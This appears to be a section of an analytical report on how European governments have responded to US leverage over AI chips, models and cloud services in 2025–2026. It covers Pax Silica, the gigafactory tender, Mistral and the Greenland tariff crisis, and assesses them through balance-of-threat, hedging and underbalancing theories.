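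European governments all rely on American computing. The market research company Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 percent of the European cloud market and European providers about 15 percent.

### The pledge to buy American chips

In July 2025, under threat of a 30 percent tariff, the Commission accepted a 15 percent tariff on most EU exports to the United States. In a joint statement on the deal on 21 August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres and planned to adopt security rules like Washington's to keep the technology from hostile countries.

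The Commission buys few chips itself and cannot order companies to buy them. The pledge is therefore mostly a forecast of what European data centre operators would have bought anyway, and weak evidence of alignment. The promise on security rules could be a larger concession, because it would bring European practice closer to American export policy.

In return, the United States promised only to "endeavor" to facilitate chip exports once those rules were in place. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission nevertheless told national governments that the joint statement guaranteed the EU's access to advanced semiconductors, and that it would ask Washington to confirm this. The need for confirmation suggests that the statement contained no such guarantee.

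Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened to impose higher tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to restrict exports of American chips to them. He did not carry out the threat against the EU, but the threat openly made access to American technology conditional on other countries changing their policies.

### Britain's Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain sought a closer arrangement with the United States. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, £22 billion of it from Microsoft. The memorandum was not legally binding and did not guarantee British users access to any AI model.

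Washington suspended the deal, which had already been signed, in December as it pressed Britain for concessions on its digital services tax and food standards. Britain had shown its political support days earlier by becoming one of the first countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration.

Britain stayed close to the United States. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology, which India also joined. It was the only European country among the ten signatories listed in Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

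Schweller's theory explains why Britain wanted the deal but not why it kept following the United States after Washington withdrew the offer. Britain's reliance on American intelligence and missiles explains this better, although the San Francisco text also required very little of Britain.

### The Greenland crisis

Trump has wanted the United States to acquire Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory, since his first term. In January 2025 he refused to rule out using force. He renewed the demand a year later, and Denmark and several allies sent a small number of soldiers to the island to prepare for exercises.

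On 17 January 2026 Trump announced a tariff on Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain that would last until the United States had a deal to buy Greenland. The rate would be 10 percent, rising to 25 percent in June. The European Parliament suspended work on the trade deal, and EU governments considered retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum, Trump said he would not use force to take Greenland. He withdrew the tariff threat later that day after meeting NATO's secretary general.

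The EU did not use its stronger option, the 2023 anti-coercion instrument. This law allows it to restrict a hostile country's services, investment and access to public contracts. Macron wanted the EU to prepare to use it, which could have meant restricting American cloud and AI companies. Trump's retreat may be evidence that resistance works, but American share prices had also fallen sharply the day before, so nobody can say how much the European response mattered.

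Denmark's arms purchases show a government unwilling to break with the United States or to rely on it completely. In September 2025 it chose a French-Italian long-range air defence system over the American Patriot, and the following month it decided to buy 16 more American F-35 fighters. This fits Haacke and Ciorciari's definition of hedging, although it involves weapons rather than AI.

### Whether Europeans still see an ally

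The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed 25,949 people in 21 countries in November 2025. In the ten EU countries it covered, an average of 16 percent saw the United States as an ally that shared their interests and values, and 20 percent saw it as a rival or an adversary. The most common answer in its recent surveys has been "necessary partner", which is much how a hedging government would describe Washington.

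In late November 2025, the French company Cluster17 polled 9,553 people in nine EU countries about Trump and Russia for the journal *Le Grand Continent*. On average, 48 percent called Trump an enemy of Europe, but the figure was 57 percent in France and only 19 percent in Poland. In Poland, 77 percent thought the risk of open war with Russia was high, compared with an average of 51 percent.

Walt would expect this pattern, since the people who fear Russia most have the most reason to think well of their protector. But questions about Trump and about the United States measure different things. A Pole might admire Trump for domestic political reasons, and a French voter might dislike him but still want American troops in Europe.

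Both surveys came before the worst of the Greenland crisis. In February 2026, Public First polled at least 2,000 people in each of five countries for Politico. About half of German adults called the United States an unreliable ally, and more French adults called it unreliable than reliable. None of these polls included a question about what people would pay for an alternative to American AI, so they are better evidence of distrust than of support for any particular response.

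### The reaction to losing Fable 5

The European Commission responded cautiously when the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It said that it was examining the consequences for European users and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Its spokesman called the episode another example of why Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026).

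Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner. In the same remarks, she called for quick adoption of measures to reduce European dependence (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). She wanted Washington to give Europe better access, but she was also preparing Europe to rely on that access less, which fits hedging better than resistance.

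Thirteen days after the cut, the EU joined Pax Silica.

### How the EU joined Pax Silica

Since March, France had held up the EU's decision on joining the US-led Pax Silica initiative. It objected that Washington would not negotiate the text, and French representatives described the initiative as an attempt to "colonise" Europe. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands strongly favoured joining, according to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*. On 27 March the member states failed to authorise the Commission to open negotiations. Agence Europe's *Pax Silica and semi-conductors* (2026) reported that France denied it was alone and said seven other countries had taken the same position.

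France eventually won some safeguards. The Commission promised to consult the Council before Pax Silica meetings and to protect European unity, because some governments feared that Washington would try to divide them. It also told them that the declaration was not legally binding and that the EU would keep control of its own regulations. Decisions on export controls and foreign investment would follow existing EU law.

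On 3 June the member states' ambassadors approved the EU's accession to the US Pax Silica initiative without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The same day, the Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package, which aims to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. When the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, it presented the two policies as compatible, arguing in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that international cooperation would contribute to the EU's sovereignty. That is true of supplies of minerals and materials that Europe buys from China, but much less true of American chips and models, because Pax Silica gives the EU no new right to them.

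Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises the EU for joining without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. A non-binding text can still matter if members later strengthen it, as Washington tried to do within five months. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and risks to their regulatory autonomy, and that there was a clash over the term "superintelligence". The EU had joined a loose group but did not automatically follow Washington into a broader one, and it was not among the signatories in San Francisco on 15 November.

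### What Europe has committed

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, its main AI investment programme, which it hoped would mobilise €200 billion of public and private money. This included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models. The Commission opened the tender for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. According to Brookings, the public commitment fell over those 18 months. The EU and national governments now offer up to €10 billion between them and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

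| Commitment | Size | Binding force |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI, February 2025 | €200 billion | None; it is a target |
| American AI chips, August 2025 | At least $40 billion | None; it is a statement of intent |
| Commission's sovereign cloud tender, October 2025 | Up to €180 million over six years | Contracts bind the Commission and its suppliers |
| Cloud and AI Development Act, June 2026 | Mainly rules for cloud services and data centres | None until Parliament and the Council adopt it |
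| Pax Silica, June 2026 | No required spending | None |
| Gigafactory tender, July 2026 | Up to €10 billion public and at least €20 billion private | None until the winning consortia sign contracts |

The largest sums are the least firmly committed. The Commission expects to choose the gigafactory consortia in early 2027, two years after it announced the programme, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). Stanciuc attributes part of the delay to a dispute between member states over how much of the EU's 2028–2034 budget should go to competitiveness.

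The gigafactories are Europe's flagship programme for technological independence, but their operators would also buy mostly American chips. These purchases would count towards the $40 billion of American chips that the EU told Trump it intended to buy. Even if the operators spent the full €30 billion on them, about $33 billion at November's exchange rate, they would fall short of that total.

Seven gigafactories would give Europeans more control over who can use the machines, which matters if an American cloud company has to cut off foreign customers. But the Commission has described a gigafactory as having about 100,000 advanced chips, so seven would have roughly 700,000, while Leicht's proposal for a joint frontier model requires about 3 million.

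In June the Commission estimated that the EU needed €320 billion over ten years to strengthen its autonomy in cloud services, AI and semiconductors, according to Agence Europe. In Dublin the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said technological sovereignty more broadly would require at least €500 billion. The gigafactory programme comes to 6 percent of that. Von der Leyen promised a financing proposal for the leaders' next meeting.

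The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could matter more than the spending, because its ownership rules would create customers for European providers without a large new fund. Its effect depends on how many services governments place in the strictest tiers, and ministries that are satisfied with their American suppliers will have reason to place as few there as possible.

### Mistral and its limits

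Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the European company most often mentioned as an alternative to American AI developers. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch company ASML. Five months later, Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round.

Many of Mistral's models are open-weight, so a European government can keep running them whatever happens to the company. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. This is one of the best European examples of an AI hedge, because it covers a service that France could not do without and the ministry accepts models that are probably weaker than the best American ones.

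Mistral itself, however, is less independent than its reputation suggests. Brookings notes that the company relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware, on Microsoft for financing and customers, and on selling computing capacity. An order restricting exports of American chips would limit which models Mistral could train or serve. France can therefore count on the Mistral models it already has, but not on a steady supply of competitive new ones.

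### Public bodies that leave American software

Several governments have begun replacing American office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025. Denmark's digital ministry announced in June 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with the free program LibreOffice, though its minister said staff could go back if the change proved too complicated. In January 2026 France decided that its civil servants would switch from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to Visio, a videoconferencing service built by the state, by 2027.

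These decisions bind users, unlike most of the announcements in Brussels. But Schleswig-Holstein started planning its move years before Trump returned to office, and expected to save more than €15 million on licences in 2026 after a one-off investment of €9 million. The policy made administrative sense because it was expected to pay for itself within a year, and the state might have adopted it even if American AI had never existed. Bavaria, another German state, was negotiating a large contract with Microsoft at about the same time.

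The French state developed Visio, so it is harder to explain as support for a local company. But governments seem to have started with the services that are easiest to replace rather than the ones they most need a backup for.

### The AI Act under pressure

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, imposes its strictest duties on uses classified as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants. The Trump administration objects to European regulation of American technology companies. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States. The AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026 commits governments to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

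In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that July, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The Commission could have proposed the same delay without American complaints, so the proposal was not necessarily a concession to Washington.

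An exemption for American developers alone, or a change that European companies opposed, would be a clearer concession. In the Pax Silica negotiations, the EU insisted in writing on its regulatory autonomy.

### Carney's visit and British coordination

Canada has looked to Europe for partners. At Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said democracies should cooperate on AI so they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres). He visited Europe in the week of 14 September. *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026), a newspaper column, presents the trip as part of a search by middle powers for a way around American policy.

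In early November, *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (The Brussels Times, 2026) linked to reports of a digital trade accord and closer defence collaboration between Canada and the EU. Such an accord makes it easier to sell services across borders, but it does not pay for chips or model training. Canada would be an obvious member of a joint project, since it has cheap electricity and strong AI researchers. It is also outside Pax Silica (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*), so it has less to lose there if Washington demands exclusivity.

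Britain has concentrated on coordinating safety research. It held the first global AI safety summit in 2023, and since December 2025 it has coordinated an international network of government institutes that test advanced models. The members include Canada, France, the EU and the United States. Coordinating the network gives Britain influence over testing methods, and its own institute has examined American models before their release. But this is not balancing, because the effort includes the United States and depends on American companies' cooperation. It also does not protect Britain from losing access to American models.

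### Whether fear of Russia predicts closeness to Washington

Walt's theory predicts that the governments most afraid of Russia will align most closely with the United States. Poland's behaviour over Greenland seems to fit. Prime Minister Donald Tusk warned that an American attack on a NATO ally would be a disaster, but he refused to send Polish soldiers to the island, and Trump left Poland off the tariff list.

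Finland shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and still sent officers to Greenland. So did Norway, which also borders Russia, and Sweden, which faces it across the Baltic Sea. Solidarity with Denmark outweighed the risk of annoying the United States, which protects them, though sending so few people may not have seemed very risky.

European membership of Pax Silica does not closely match the level of threat from Russia either. In June 2026 the Dutch, German, Greek, Finnish, Norwegian, Swedish and British governments were all members in their own right, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) does not name France, Denmark or Poland.

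| Government | Danger from Russia | Reliance on American defence | Pax Silica in its own name, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Very high | Very high | Not named |
| Denmark | High | High, despite Greenland | Not named |
| Germany | High | High | Yes |
| Britain | Moderate | High, especially for missiles and intelligence | Yes |
| France | Moderate | Lowest of the five | Not named |

The ratings of danger and reliance are judgements based on geography, troops and weapons. Poland is the hardest case for Walt's theory, which predicts that it should have been among the first to join. But the EU's signature already covered Poland, so the absence of a separate one does not show reluctance. Washington was also looking for countries with useful parts of the supply chain, and Poland has no speciality comparable to the Netherlands' lithography machines, the German optics inside them, or the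 large telecommunications companies of Finland and Sweden.

Poland has also been willing to annoy Washington over technology. In March 2025 its digital minister announced plans to tax large technology companies, and Trump's nominee for ambassador to Poland threatened retaliation. A government willing to accept almost any terms for protection would not have announced such a plan.

Fear of Russia helps explain what Europeans think of Trump and which weapons they buy, but it does not explain their AI policies well. Dependence on American defence explains those policies slightly better, since it accounts for the difference between Britain and France, which are about equally far from Russia. With only five governments to compare, even this finding is tentative.

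### Balancing, hedging or talk

European officials use "digital sovereignty" to describe policies with very different aims. The EU defines it as the ability "to develop, control and scale" critical technologies, infrastructure, services and data (quoted in Wang, 2026, *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI*). That definition is broad enough to justify both a frontier model meant to end American dominance and a backup server for one hospital.

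Very little of what Europe has done would reduce America's ability to dictate terms to other countries. No European government is paying for a frontier model on Leicht's scale, and none has threatened to withhold lithography machines. The EU's objections to the wider Pax Silica pact are better evidence of soft balancing, because governments wanted to limit an American plan and used an institution to do it. But their main concern seems to have been keeping control over their own laws, which they would want no matter who proposed the pact.

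The EU is not turning to China either. The Chinese academic in Wang's article urges Beijing to make its products "indispensable" to middle powers. But on 23 October 2026 the Commission said it had received no formal invitation to join China's AI organisation, according to EconoTimes.

The French defence agreement with Mistral is a hedge, and the Commission's cloud tender may be one if it pays more for European control. The gigafactories could become one if their operators reserve capacity for essential services in an emergency, but they will be industrial policy rather than a hedge if the operators sell all the capacity to start-ups at a subsidised price. The €200 billion and €500 billion figures are still mostly uncommitted, because nobody has agreed who will pay.

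### Underbalancing

Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2004) seeks to explain why governments talk about a danger but spend little on it. He calls this underbalancing, when a threatened state responds too weakly or not at all, although it has the means to do more. Waltz treats the state as a single actor that sees a threat and reacts, but Schweller argues that the response depends on whether leaders can agree, persuade the public and survive politically while paying for it. His examples include Britain and France before the Second World War.

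He names four domestic conditions that decide the outcome:

- **Elite consensus:** whether leaders agree that a threat exists and on how to meet it.
- **Elite cohesion:** whether rival factions divide the political leadership.
- **Social cohesion:** whether the public is united enough to accept sacrifices.
- **Government vulnerability:** whether the government risks losing power if it acts.

European governments disagree with one another and are divided at home. French officials called Pax Silica colonisation, while Germany pressed to join. In January 2026 Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, who admires Trump and is a rival of Prime Minister Tusk, vetoed a law that would have put the EU's rules on online platforms into effect in Poland. The French parliament brought down two prime ministers in disputes over public finances, in December 2024 and September 2025, so any French government would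 struggle to find billions for an AI reserve.

Divisions between countries make the problem worse. Brookings describes member states competing over where to put the computers, which company should lead and who should pay. The EU's long-term budget requires unanimity, so one government can block a large increase. Schweller devised his theory for individual states, and the EU has to coordinate 27 governments on top of the domestic obstacles he describes. Some governments may also be free-riding, which would happen even if each were united internally.

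But the same divided governments have found large sums for other purposes. In March 2025, within a month of an election, German politicians assembled a two-thirds majority to change the constitution, creating a €500 billion infrastructure fund and exempting most defence spending from the borrowing limit. In May the EU agreed to lend its members up to €150 billion for weapons. France's politics were no calmer then, and the EU still needed its members' support.

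European leaders agreed that Russia was dangerous, but few of them describe American AI as a comparable threat, and Virkkunen responded to the June order by insisting on partnership. A weak response to something that leaders do not regard as much of a threat is not underbalancing. The term would fit better if confidential assessments showed that they privately feared American coercion through AI but could not get the money approved. Denmark comes closest to fitting it, since its intelligence service did warn about the United States, but a country of six million people could not build a frontier model alone, however united it was.

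Schweller's theory is more useful for explaining Europe's weak hedging. Most governments say they need some protection against a cut-off, and reserves for hospitals, power grids and defence would cost far less than €500 billion. They could afford this protection but have funded little of it. Short political horizons and arguments over national shares explain that failure better than a lack of fear does.

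### Verdicts on Europe

Walt's balance-of-threat theory best explains why European governments are not balancing against the American lead in AI. Most still see Russia as the main danger and the United States as a careless or overbearing protector. The theory is worse at predicting which governments will move closest to the United States on AI. The size of the American lead would be a better explanation than fear of Russia if Russia stopped threatening Europe and governments still did not try to reduce American leverage after another crisis like the one over Greenland.

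Bandwagoning for profit explains Britain's interest in the Tech Prosperity Deal, but Britain stayed close to Washington after the deal stalled. The EU made its chip pledge as part of a bargain to avoid higher tariffs, so it was responding more to pressure than to hope of gain. Schweller's case would be stronger if a European government gave up regulations or export controls it valued in return for a guaranteed supply of chips or models.

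Europe's AI policy as a whole is best described as limited hedging. Governments keep buying American services, and a few have paid for alternatives they control. The choice of gigafactory consortia in early 2027 and the final text of the Cloud and AI Development Act will show whether governments mean to protect essential services or mainly to support European companies. If access were cut again and hospitals and power companies still had no tested fallback, it would be hard to keep calling the policy a hedge.

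Underbalancing explains part of the gap between promises and spending, especially the quarrels over who should host and pay for shared computing. It cannot explain why European governments have not made a larger effort to resist the United States unless their leaders come to see American AI as a threat that warrants one.
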